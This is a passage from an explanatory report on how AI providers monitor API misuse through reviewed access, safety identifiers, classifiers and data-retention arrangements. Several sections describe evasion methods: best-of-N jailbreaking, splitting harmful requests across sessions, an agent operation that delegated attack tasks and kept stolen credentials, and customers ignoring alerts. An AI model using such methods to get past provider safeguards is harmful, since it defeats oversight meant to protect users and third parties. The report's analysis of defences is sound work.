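The rule puts more pressure on intermediaries that operate openly. Huxiu's main example is b.ai, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun launched in May 2026 and which had more than two million users by early July. Its users can log in through a blockchain and pay anonymously. Huxiu argues that this conflicts with the duty to investigate misuse, so b.ai must either change substantially or stop offering GPT. An intermediary could ban an anonymous account without knowing who owns it, but the ban won't achieve much if the owner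 can open another account for free and just as anonymously.

Huxiu also suspects commercial motives. Cheap resale reduces OpenAI's revenue, and approval shifts some of the work of policing small, risky customers to intermediaries. Approval may also protect established companies such as OpenRouter from new competitors. Much of this is speculation, but an approval rule can serve OpenAI's interests in both safety and profit.

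### Reviewed access for security and biology

Sometimes a permitted request looks the same as a prohibited one. A security tester hired by a hospital to find weaknesses in its network may ask a model to break into it, and a criminal may type the same words. The model provider needs to know who is asking and whether they have permission, but the prompt can't reliably establish either.

Granting access has become riskier as models have improved. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra as its first model with Critical cybersecurity capability. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing it at every stage.

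OpenAI runs a reviewed programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that approval under the programme's Daybreak Blue tier applies only to a particular person or service, organisation, project, model and product. A second tier, Daybreak Red, requires separate approval. Its purposes, listed in OpenAI's *Changelog*, include authorised penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses) and checking whether a flaw can be exploited.

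Within the customer's account, an owner of the organisation must also switch on access for a specific project, which can't be the default one, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. For GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model also rated Critical, the customer must first list the internet addresses from which it will send requests. A security company with approval for a project that tests clients' networks can't use that approval for its customer-service chatbot, and someone who steals the chatbot's key can't use it to access the cyber model.

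OpenAI still monitors approved customers' requests automatically. It also advises developers whose agents can take sensitive actions to check each action against the approved scope and keep audit logs. OpenAI can confirm that the security company is genuine, but that company has to confirm that the hospital agreed to the test.

Customers can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's usage policy permits security research that the system's owner has authorised, but an automated block may stop that work. Verification can relax the block, though the usage policy still applies. Similarly, a vaccine researcher might need pathogen information that Anthropic would withhold from an unknown user.

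OpenAI also requires approval for certain uses. The October 2025 version of its usage policy required it for national security and intelligence uses, and the November 2026 version added law enforcement. OpenAI considers who the partner is, what it proposes to do, its safeguards and its commitments to comply. An approval covers only the agreed partner, use and conditions. The exemption for integrated models applies only to the rule on intermediaries, so a company that builds a model into report-writing software for police may still need approval.

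### Approval or monitoring?

Reviewing every application would cost far more than reviewing a few risky ones. Suppose a review takes two hours and costs $200. That is less than one percent of the $24,000 a year that the tutoring company pays for its model, but more than the $120 a year that a hobbyist pays at $10 a month. Reviewing 30,000 developers would take 60,000 hours, or about 33 people working full-time for a year. Automated monitoring costs little per request, so a model provider can afford to apply it to hobbyists as well.

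Review also causes delay. In the forum thread *Sent In The Form For Application Approval Months Ago With No Response*, a developer waited nearly two months for an answer from OpenAI, then learned that it had abolished app review the month before. Cloud hosts can be slow too. Shen (2025), in *Access to Azure GPT-Image-1 Approval Progress*, described a company with an enterprise subscription to Microsoft's cloud that had waited over a month for access to an OpenAI image model. People rarely post online about quick approvals, so these cases are weak evidence of typical waiting times. Still, such delays might make a small company hesitate to build its only product on a model that it may not get.

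Small developers can also be shut out. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a customer with a business account older than ChatGPT couldn't verify the business after using their ID to verify a personal account. A reply suggested using another ID or waiting 90 days. A large company can ask another employee to verify, but someone working alone may have no one to ask. OpenAI says it can't manually override a verification result or give more details about a decision, which makes mistakes hard to correct. However, explaining every refusal would also help dishonest applicants adjust their next attempt.

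Even a careful review becomes outdated. The tutoring company could add a companion chatbot six months after launch, and a gateway gains new customers every day. Tying approval to one project and model, as OpenAI does for cyber work, limits how far a use can depart from what was approved. A model provider could also require new approval for major changes, but it can't predict from a review what a particular user will type next week.

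Approval makes most sense for work such as penetration testing, where there are relatively few applicants, a mistake could do serious harm, and the provider can't tell from the prompt whether the user has permission. Approving intermediaries also makes sense, provided OpenAI checks that they keep policing their customers once approved. For an ordinary application like the tutoring app, OpenAI's 2022 decision to rely on monitoring still seems right, but monitoring works well only if the model provider can tell one pupil from another.

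## What a model provider can see of another company's users

When a fifteen-year-old asks an AI tutor for a starvation diet, the message goes first to the tutoring company's server, which puts together a request and sends it to the model provider. Almost everything the provider can learn about the pupil is in that request, and the tutoring company decides most of what goes into it.

### Inside one request

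Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the technical reference for requests to Claude, lists every field a developer can send. Only the model name, the maximum length of the answer, and the messages are required. A few of the fields matter for enforcement, as does the key that identifies the account.

| Part of the request | In the tutoring app | What the model provider learns |
|---|---|---|
| API key | The company's key | Which customer is calling, but not which pupil |
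| System prompt (optional) | "Help pupils with school subjects" | What the product is for, and anything the company adds about the user |
| Messages | The algebra questions, the answers and the request for a diet | What the pupil typed, as far as the company passes it on |
| Tools (optional) | A function that looks up homework | What the model can ask the app to do |
| User identifier (optional) | A random-looking code | Which requests came from the same pupil |

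The model doesn't retain earlier requests, so an app normally sends the whole conversation again with each new message. If the pupil spent twenty minutes on algebra before asking about food, Anthropic receives the algebra too, unless the company has trimmed it. Since November, developers have also been able to leave a conversation on Anthropic's server and send only the new messages, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Either way, Anthropic can connect the messages within one conversation, but it can't easily connect them to a conversation the same pupil starts the next day.

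Requests don't normally include the pupil's name or age. *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check of government-issued photo ID for Anthropic's own users, but the pupil isn't one of them. Anthropic also can't tell whether the pupil has a second account with the tutoring company or uses a different app built on the same model.

The provider usually can't see what people do with the output either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages, which reached their targets through texts, Facebook replies and social media adverts. A provider can see the text in the request but not the people who later receive it. Applications that let a model use tools are a partial exception. When the model generates a tool call, the provider sees the proposed action, and it also sees the result if the application sends it back.

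A provider also can't see requests sent to other companies' models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes a Russian influence operation that reportedly used ChatGPT to write prompts for other AI models that generate video. A developer can also split its traffic between providers for innocent reasons. If the tutoring company sent algebra questions to a cheap model and essays to a better one from another provider, each provider would see only part of what the pupil does.

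### How a provider monitors traffic

The fastest check is a classifier that scores each request while the user waits. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 models by risk, with particular attention to biology and chemistry. If a request looks suspicious, OpenAI may hold back the answer while it runs further checks, and the user sees nothing if the request fails. A developer using Claude may receive a refusal labelled with a category, such as "cyber".

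A provider can also look for patterns across many requests. OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards, for example, respond when suspicious activity in a customer's traffic passes certain thresholds. A question about scanning a network for open ports is unremarkable on its own but stands out when it is one of forty about forty different companies.

People then read some of the flagged traffic. OpenAI has said it uses both automated systems and human reviewers, and it reviews cybersecurity cases by hand before restricting an individual end user. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud, warns that detection may be less accurate when nobody reviews the flags. Anthropic requires human review by default for approved cybersecurity access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support this review, so only Bedrock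 customers with an exemption can get this access.

### Misuse that no single message reveals

A pupil with an eating disorder might ask on Monday how many calories are in an apple, on Wednesday how long a person can go without food, and on Friday how to make a skipped lunch less obvious, without ever asking outright for a starvation diet. A classifier that saw only Monday's question would have no reason to flag it. People can also avoid detection deliberately by spreading a harmful request over several sessions, as Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* notes.

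A model provider sees especially little of another company's users under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider doesn't store prompts and outputs after answering. The safeguards OpenAI has used for these customers check each request separately, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which checks for misuse across related interactions. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*. OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers at the time.

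Other misuse becomes visible only when many accounts are compared. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find it without having staff read large numbers of conversations. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model then describes each group. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) reproduces the prompt for that last step, which limits each group's name to ten words and gives "Generate blog spam for gambling websites" as a good example. *Clio* (2024) reports that the system uncovered a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. Any one of those conversations could have looked like ordinary marketing work. Anthropic also used Clio to find topics that its classifiers flagged too often or too rarely.

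Anthropic lets only authorized safety staff trace a suspicious group to the individual accounts in it. This works well on Anthropic's own chatbot, where each account usually belongs to one person. If the group came from the tutoring app, staff would find only the tutoring company's account. The published results of *Clio* exclude all API customers, so they give little evidence of how well the method works on other companies' products.

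### When context decides

Some material breaks the rules no matter who sends it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse and exploitation to the US clearing house for such reports, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It made 12,614 of these after software matched an upload to known abuse material, which Anthropic can do without knowing the user's age or purpose.

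Many other rules depend on facts outside the conversation, such as whether a security tester has permission or how old a user is. A 25-year-old nutrition student and a 15-year-old pupil could both ask for a week of meals at 600 calories a day, but OpenAI's rule on dieting protects only the pupil.

The developer can supply some of this context in the system prompt. If the tutoring company writes that its users are 11 to 16 years old, the model can answer more cautiously, and a classifier that reads the system prompt can treat the request as coming from a child. This takes almost no effort and may help the pupil more than any later investigation. But the provider has to trust what the developer writes, and a dishonest developer could claim that every user is a doctor.

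### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of the tutoring app's million daily requests break a rule, which is ten times the rate assumed earlier. The classifier catches 95 percent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of other requests.

- It correctly flags 95 of the 100 violations.
- It wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other 999,900 requests, or about 1,000.
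- In total it flags about 1,095 requests, of which 95, or 9 percent, are violations.

So about ten in eleven flags are wrong, even though the classifier correctly passes 99.9 percent of harmless requests. At the earlier rate of ten violations a day, fewer than 1 percent of the flags would be correct. Checking the 1,095 daily flags at two minutes each would take more than 36 hours of work, for a customer that pays about $67 a day.

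The provider could raise the classifier's threshold for flagging a request. Suppose this reduced the wrong flags to 100 but also lowered the share of violations caught to 60 percent. The classifier would then flag 160 requests, of which 60, or 38 percent, would be violations. But it would miss 40 violations a day instead of five. The provider might accept that for rude messages but not for requests for help with a nerve agent.

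Error rates are mostly unpublished and probably differ a lot by subject. Since September 2026, Anthropic has charged for a refusal that Claude makes before producing any output only if it falls in one of three categories, including biology, where Anthropic measures few false positives. This suggests that Anthropic is less sure that refusals in other categories are correct. OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity safeguards occasionally flag legitimate defensive work.

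Anthropic also reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11 percent of those appealed. That rate isn't comparable with the 9 percent above, because Anthropic may look at much more than one flag before banning an account, and people who were wrongly banned may be more likely to appeal. The reversals do show that mistakes persist after the first flag, even where Anthropic has a direct relationship with the user.

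### Grouping flags by end user

A provider can do much better if it knows which flags belong to the same person. The tutoring app has 50,000 users who each send twenty requests a day. Suppose ten of them commit all 100 violations, ten each. The classifier will flag each of them nine or ten times on a typical day.

The 1,000 wrong flags, by contrast, are spread over nearly 50,000 people. If they are distributed randomly, most users get none, about a thousand get one, and only about nine innocent users get two or more in a day. Some innocent user will get three or more only about once every eighteen days. So if the provider reviews everyone with at least three flags, it will find all ten violators and almost nobody else. A reviewer then has ten cases to check instead of 1,095 flags, even though the classifier is no better than before.

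In practice, though, false positives aren't randomly distributed. A pupil writing an essay about anorexia could set off the classifier with every question. Because apps resend the conversation with each message, the classifier could also flag the same misread sentence several times. A sensible provider would therefore count separate conversations as well as requests, and still have someone read the conversations before acting.

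Grouping also does little about people who break a rule once. If 100 users each made one forbidden request, 95 of them would have one flag each, just like the thousand or so innocent users. For those requests, the provider depends on the classifier, the model's refusal, or the tutoring company.

With only the API key, OpenAI couldn't group the flags this way. All 1,095 would belong to the same customer, and OpenAI would see only that about 0.1 percent of the tutoring company's traffic looked suspicious. It couldn't tell whether the flags came from ten persistent users or from a thousand who were flagged by chance.

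### How safety identifiers work

A *safety identifier* is a stable code, without the end user's name, that the developer sends with each request so that the model provider can tell which requests came from the same person. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these codes for products in which individual users interact with a model, but doesn't require them. They replace an older field called "user", according to OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier*. Anthropic has a similar optional field, which it says it may use to help detect abuse. Its *API Safeguards Tools* says that identifiers let Anthropic locate violations more precisely.

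Both companies tell developers to hash the identifier. A hash function turns any text, such as an email address, into a string of characters that looks random. The same address always produces the same string, so the provider can group requests, but nobody can run the function backwards to recover the address. The tutoring company would do this in three steps:

1. Take something that stays the same for each pupil, such as an account number or email address.
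2. Hash it on the company's own server.
3. Send the result with every request that the pupil makes.

Hashing an email address doesn't reliably hide it, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. And if two apps hash the same address in the same way, they produce the same code, so a model provider could connect a pupil's homework with their conversations in a mental health app. The tutoring company can prevent both by mixing a secret key into the calculation, or by sending a random code and keeping a private record of which pupil it belongs to.

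What the code is based on also affects enforcement. If a banned pupil opens a new account with the same email address, a code based on the account number changes, but one based on the email address doesn't. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI suggests a code for the session. That groups the messages from one visit, but a returning visitor may look like a new person.

The developer also has to send the code with each API and session it uses, because OpenAI doesn't carry it over from one to another. If the tutoring company added a voice tutor and forgot to send the code, any flags from a pupil's voice sessions would be left out of that pupil's count.

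A gateway adds another step at which the code could get lost. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) explains how one gateway passes it on. The developer gives Vercel a single code of up to 64 characters, and Vercel puts it into whichever field the model provider uses. OpenAI and Meta receive it as a safety identifier, and Anthropic receives it as a user ID. If OpenAI's service fails and Vercel sends the request to Claude instead, the same code goes with it. Each provider can then group the requests it receives, but neither can see the pupil's requests to the other.

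Anthropic went further in October 2026 with user profiles, which let a company that runs a platform or gateway, or resells access, register the customers behind its requests. Anthropic's *Create User Profile* distinguishes a profile for an individual end user from one for a business that buys resold access to Claude. If the tutoring company bought Claude through a reseller, the reseller could register it as a business, and Anthropic would at least know which app a request came from. A profile can include a country, a sign-up date, the account's status, and hashed versions of a name and email address, all of which are optional.

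A profile can also record that the provider has approved a user. Under Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, someone who uses Claude through another company's coding tool can ask that company for a link, connect their profile to an Anthropic account, and apply for access themselves. Anthropic itself checks who they are before approving them.

Most of the other details depend on the developer's honesty, and Anthropic's *List User Profiles* says that Anthropic doesn't verify them. All safety identifiers have the same weakness, because a developer whose product exists to break the rules can leave them out or invent a new one for each request. Identifiers help a provider find users who misuse a legitimate app, but they do little against an app built for misuse. In that case the provider has to judge the app's traffic as a whole, and missing or constantly changing identifiers might themselves be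 a reason for suspicion.

### Is the gain worth the loss of privacy?

The main privacy objection is that an identifier links separate conversations into a record of one person. Hashing hides the pupil's email address, but the pupil may type their own name, school or illness. The identifier can then connect a name typed in one conversation to months of others, including some the pupil would never have wanted their name on. Pupils may not realise that any company other than the tutoring app's developer is involved.

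Children who use a tutoring app that runs on Claude might also struggle to find out what the app's company sends to Anthropic and why. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* doesn't apply to people who use Claude through another company's app. For them, Anthropic treats that company as the "controller", the party that decides how to use personal data, and directs them to its policy. The tutoring company is therefore responsible for explaining to children what it shares.

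Monitoring without identifiers isn't necessarily more private. In the example above, a reviewer without them would have to open about 1,000 harmless conversations a day to find 95 violations. With identifiers, the reviewer could concentrate on ten users and leave nearly everyone else's conversations unread. However, the provider would have a more complete view of those ten users and might later use the identifiers for something else.

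Summaries such as Clio's avoid some of this reading, but *CLIOPATRA* describes an attack that extracts private information from them. A description precise enough to help a safety team can also reveal something about the people it covers. *Urania* (2025) points out that earlier systems for analysing conversations offered no formal privacy guarantee, and proposes one based on differential privacy. This technique adds a measured amount of randomness, so that the results would look almost the same whether or not any one conversation was included. It works well for learning how people in general use a model, but much less well for enforcement, because a result that barely changes when one conversation is removed can't reveal the one pupil who is asking about starvation.

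For the tutoring app, an identifier made with a secret key seems worth sending, because it lets OpenAI tell pupils apart but makes it hard to follow them into other apps. Alternatively, the company could keep the identifiers to itself and group messages by pupil on its own server, where it already knows who sent each one. OpenAI returns moderation scores with the model's answer on request, so the company could count each pupil's flags without telling OpenAI which pupil they concern. This is the most private arrangement, and the company may also know the pupil's age. But it works only if the company does the counting, which OpenAI would have no way to check.

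## Who keeps and reviews the records

To detect a pattern that develops over several days, someone has to store people's prompts from the first day on, and many businesses don't want another company storing theirs. In 2026, their objections led Anthropic and OpenAI to change where they keep records from their strongest models and who may read those records.

### Why detection needs stored records

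Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, an attack that is easy to miss without records. The attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping the model will answer one. If each version has a 1 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. A system can detect the repeated attempts by comparing the requests, but without records it treats them as 300 unrelated prompts, nearly all of which the model refused.

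Other attackers spread their work across innocent-looking requests. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. AI agents can divide work in the same way. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

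Instead of keeping the full text, a model provider could, for example, store only a classifier's score for each request and the user's safety identifier. That would probably expose the 300 jailbreak attempts, because many of them would score highly. But a question about remote access or a pupil's question about the calories in an apple might score close to zero, and adding up low scores won't reveal what the questions mean together. A reviewer also needs the text, or a detailed summary of it, to tell whether an alert is correct.

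Keeping the text creates privacy and legal risks. If the tutoring app handled a million requests a day, a 30-day record would hold 30 million requests at a time, including whatever pupils had typed about their families and health. A thief could steal those records, and a court could order their disclosure. Banks, hospitals and law firms may also have legal duties that restrict who can see their clients' information, even if nobody misuses it.

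### Thirty days, or none

The usual retention period is 30 days. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which can contain prompts, responses and classifier results, for up to 30 days. It keeps them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to prevent harm. An answer on Microsoft Q&A (2025) gives the same period for OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud, where Microsoft holds the records and OpenAI can't see them.

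Keeping records for thirty days lets a model provider connect a pupil's question on Monday with another on Friday, but it is less useful for complaints. If parents discover the starvation diet six weeks later, the provider has probably deleted the conversation, unless something flagged it at the time. The tutoring company may then have the only copy.

OpenAI offers approved customers two ways to keep their content out of the abuse logs, called zero data retention and modified abuse monitoring. They differ mainly in that zero data retention also prevents some features from storing conversations for later use. In exchange for either, customers become responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. This is stricter than the duty in OpenAI's main contract not to "permit" violations, and it applies to the customers whose users OpenAI can monitor least.

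OpenAI's zero data retention arrangement has exceptions. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an uploaded image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review. OpenAI can also withdraw the arrangement from a particular customer for particular models when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. But it must first notify the customer in writing, which gives a guilty customer time to stop or move elsewhere.

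Microsoft's version of modified abuse monitoring removes human reviewers. In the ordinary process, as Microsoft describes it, an AI model may review content that the automated checks flag. Microsoft employees read flagged content only in some cases, such as when the automated review's confidence is too low. They need a manager's approval to access it, and for services in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are located there too.

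Customers with highly sensitive data can apply for the modified version. Once Microsoft approves them, human review stops and, according to the Microsoft Q&A answer, Microsoft no longer stores their prompts or outputs. Automated detection continues, and if it confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. But Microsoft has no stored conversation to check the explanation against, so it has to rely heavily on what the customer says.

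Although a hospital with this arrangement is unlikely to be planning a cyberattack, a criminal who steals its API key may be planning one and would benefit from the same privacy.

### The dispute over Claude on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs Bedrock, used to promise that model providers would never see its customers' prompts. That promise covered every Claude model before Claude Fable 5, including Opus 4.8, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*. The promise helped companies get Bedrock through internal legal and security reviews.

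Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, a limited-access version of the same model with fewer safeguards. From launch, it required 30-day data retention for both models on every platform, even for customers who had zero data retention for other models. To use either model on Bedrock, customers had to turn on "provider_data_share", a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where people could review them. AWS warned in its launch notice, as quoted by InfoQ, that customers' data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary".

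The June version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* instead said that Bedrock customers' retained data would stay in their AWS environment. AWS's account matches the setting that customers had to turn on. Anthropic's page said details would follow when the models became available, so it may have described a plan that wasn't ready at launch.

Customers objected to the rule and to how it was introduced. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that Bedrock's whole value was its neutral position between companies and model providers, and that without it Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service with fewer features. Companies in regulated industries would have to amend data-processing agreements and add Anthropic to their lists of companies that handle their data. One Reddit commenter's company had an agreement with AWS, but not with Anthropic, of the kind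 US law requires for health data. A German commenter called the change a "deal breaker".

Farris also pointed out that the setting went live at the same minute as the models, with no advance notice to security teams. AWS provided a way to block data sharing across an organisation, but put the instructions in a subsection of its documentation and didn't announce them. A developer with the right permissions could have started sending company data to Anthropic before the security team knew this was possible.

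On June 12, three days after launch, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke everyone's access to both models, citing a US government export control directive. The revocation was unrelated to the privacy complaints, and Fable 5 later returned to Bedrock with the retention requirement.

In an August risk report, Anthropic called the requirement essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests, though it expected the rule to be unpopular and to endanger its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Companies don't often adopt rules they expect to drive customers away, so this is some evidence that Anthropic believed its argument, but it doesn't show how many attacks the records have helped to catch.

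The arrangement on Bedrock is now different. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS doesn't share customers' content with model providers, and "provider_data_share" is an old setting that no longer shares anything. Customers now choose among three main modes:

- **none**: AWS stores nothing.
- **default**: AWS follows the model's own retention rule and may keep data for safety purposes.
- **aws_review**: AWS may keep prompts and outputs, and its staff may read them if the model provider requires human review.

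Each model has a minimum mode. Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 require aws_review, so a request to one of them from an account set to "none" normally fails. Under aws_review, AWS keeps the account's Fable traffic for up to 30 days. The setting doesn't affect models that need no retention, so a company that turns it on to use Fable 5.2 can still use Opus 4.8 without AWS storing anything. The company can also limit the setting to one project.

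Anthropic therefore still requires someone to review the records, but AWS does it. AWS can email a customer to ask about a suspected violation and may suspend customers who break the rules or don't reply. This is a much more active role than Klyman found in 2024, when there was little evidence that cloud hosts enforced other companies' policies. Anthropic has to trust AWS to recognise violations of a policy that AWS didn't write.

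For most of the OpenAI models it offers, AWS stores only the traffic that classifiers flag, again for up to 30 days, whereas it stores all traffic for Fable models, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. In the earlier example, a classifier flagged about 1,095 of the tutoring app's million daily requests. Storing only those would mean keeping about 33,000 requests at a time instead of 30 million. This is much better for privacy, but AWS would lose the innocent-looking requests whose purpose becomes clear only alongside later ones.

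### Records in the customer's own cloud

Both model providers proposed letting customers hold the records themselves. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on August 19, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1. Anthropic worked on its design with more than 100 customers and a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many of these companies understood why Anthropic wanted the records but found it difficult to let Anthropic hold them.

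With all its options switched on, EFS works in four steps:

1. The customer's prompts and outputs go into its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys.
2. An automated system looks through recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or use of stolen credentials.
3. If the system finds a worrying pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or responses.
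4. The customer's security team collects the alert, looks at the company's own records and decides what to do.

Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud host's can read the conversations. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud host also runs the automated system, so the data never leaves the host's environment. Customers can choose customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review separately. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay for their own storage.

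EFS was in public beta by late November. Pogorelec reported on November 25 that it was available to eligible organisations directly from Anthropic and through Bedrock and Google Cloud, and that support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come. While they wait, eligible customers can use Fable models with zero data retention. On Bedrock this temporary arrangement ends on December 31, 2026. After that, the automated checks will need up to 30 days of records from these customers as well.

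Application developers may find it hard to qualify for the temporary arrangement. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits it to eligible customers' "own internal business applications". A developer whose product is built on Claude may extend it to the product's business customers, but only on terms agreed with Anthropic. A bank whose analysts use Fable to write reports fits the internal-use requirement well. The tutoring company doesn't, because its users are children outside the company. If it used Fable 5.2, Anthropic or its cloud host would keep the pupils' messages for 30 days. At the price it pays, however, it is almost certainly using a much cheaper model that the new rule doesn't cover.

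OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing on September 22, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. When a classifier refers an exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage, where the customer must keep them for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of where the records are but no copies. If the customer manages its own keys, OpenAI can't decrypt the records with its key alone.

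OpenAI says it can use an alert's category and severity to decide whether to act against the customer. Anthropic's announcement says alerts go directly to the customer but doesn't say whether Anthropic also sees them. If Anthropic doesn't, a customer could receive repeated serious warnings without the company knowing.

Both companies say these systems preserve zero data retention, which is true only in the sense that the model provider doesn't keep the data. Convective, a consultancy, points out that customers may now have up to 30 days of encrypted conversations in their own storage, which their own access rules have to cover. Neither system works for a company that chose zero data retention so that no record would exist.

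OpenAI has another option for customers when it withdraws their existing privacy arrangement for a particular model. It stores their content in encrypted form on its own infrastructure, and its staff don't read it unless the law requires them to.

### Four places to keep the records

The main designs differ in who can investigate an alert and what evidence is available to support a sanction.

| Who holds the records | Who detects misuse | Who can read flagged conversations | Who can impose a sanction |
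|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider (Fable 5.2 bought directly from Anthropic) | Anthropic's automated systems | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers | Anthropic, with the conversation as evidence |
| Cloud host (Fable 5.2 on Bedrock) | AWS's automated systems | AWS reviewers | AWS, with the conversation as evidence |
| Customer (EFS or Private Safety Processing) | Automated systems run by the model provider or cloud host | The customer's own staff | The customer, against its users; the model provider or cloud host, against the customer, usually without seeing the conversation |
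| Nobody (ordinary zero data retention) | Classifiers that check each request as it arrives | Nobody, unless the customer keeps its own copy | The model provider or cloud host, with little evidence beyond the classifier's result |

A model provider can block a request in all four designs, because blocking doesn't require a record. The application developer can also close a user's account in any of them.

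A model provider has the best chance of enforcing its own policy if it keeps the records itself. Anthropic can compare traffic from many customers, so it might notice an attacker who uses one company's stolen key on Monday and another's on Tuesday. If each company holds its own records, the automated system can make that connection only if it can search all of them. The public descriptions of EFS mention looking across a single customer's sessions and accounts, but not across different customers.

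The cloud host has some of the same advantages. It already holds much of its customers' sensitive data, so allowing it to store prompts is a smaller step than sending them to another company. It is also separate from the customer it reviews, though it earns money from that customer and might be reluctant to lose a large one.

### Can a customer review alerts about itself?

Customers have good reason to investigate when they are the victims. A bank wants to know if a thief is using its API key, or if one of its AI agents has broken into a database it wasn't supposed to reach. It can also find out quickly whether suspicious activity was authorised, by asking the employee who started it.

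Anthropic's argument for EFS relies on cases like these. Large companies have long monitored their own staff for misconduct, and they already have people trained and cleared to read privileged legal documents or reports about drug safety. Anthropic still thinks human review is useful, because people can confirm real misuse and dismiss false alarms, but it has concluded that at these companies the customer's own staff should do the reviewing.

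Alerting the customer works badly if the customer is responsible for the misuse. A company that sells hacking services would receive an alert about its own attack and could ignore it. It might also use the alert to work out which behaviour the system had detected.

A more common problem may be an application developer that isn't malicious but would lose money by acting. Suppose the developer gets an alert about a business client that pays it $5,000 a month. Closing the account would cost it $60,000 a year. Ignoring the alert has no consequences for the developer unless the client causes harm that someone traces back to it, or the model provider finds out. The developer might honestly persuade itself that the client's explanation is good enough.

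Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, considers the technology entirely feasible but thinks verification is difficult, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's system. He notes that security companies have worked with signals derived from data for a generation. In his view, Anthropic had wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to hold only the alert and leave the case with the customer. He made this comparison before Anthropic announced EFS, which brought Anthropic much closer to OpenAI's position. Gogia also argues that zero data retention has moved the work of investigating incidents to the customer.

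A criminal or a hospital's authorised penetration tester could trigger the same high-severity cybersecurity alert, and OpenAI can't tell which if the alert gives only a category and severity. If OpenAI suspends the customer immediately, it will sometimes punish an innocent company, but if it waits for an explanation, it has to rely on what the suspected company says. Customers can share their records to support an appeal, and innocent customers will often want to. But a refusal doesn't prove guilt, because some customers, such as law firms, may have no right to show their clients' documents to OpenAI.

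Anthropic's main protection is choosing who gets the arrangement. A large bank has regulators, a professional security team and a reputation to lose, so it is much less likely than an anonymous startup to ignore a serious alert. Anthropic also still runs real-time classifiers on the traffic of customers with temporary zero data retention, and it can withdraw that arrangement in response to misuse. These safeguards seem adequate for companies that use a model internally, but they would be a poor basis for extending self-review to gateways, or to apps with thousands of users the developer has never met.

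The customer and the model provider could agree on an outside auditor who would read the records behind the most serious alerts and report only whether the customer had dealt with them properly. That would cost money and let another person see sensitive data, but the model provider would no longer have to take the customer's word.

### Classified use and the Pentagon

None of this helps much if the customer can't legally show its records to an outsider. In November 2024, Anthropic announced a partnership with AWS and Palantir, a company that makes data-analysis software for defence and intelligence agencies. The partnership would give US agencies access to Claude through Palantir's platform, including for classified work. Like the tutoring company, Palantir provides the product, and the government's analysts are the end users.

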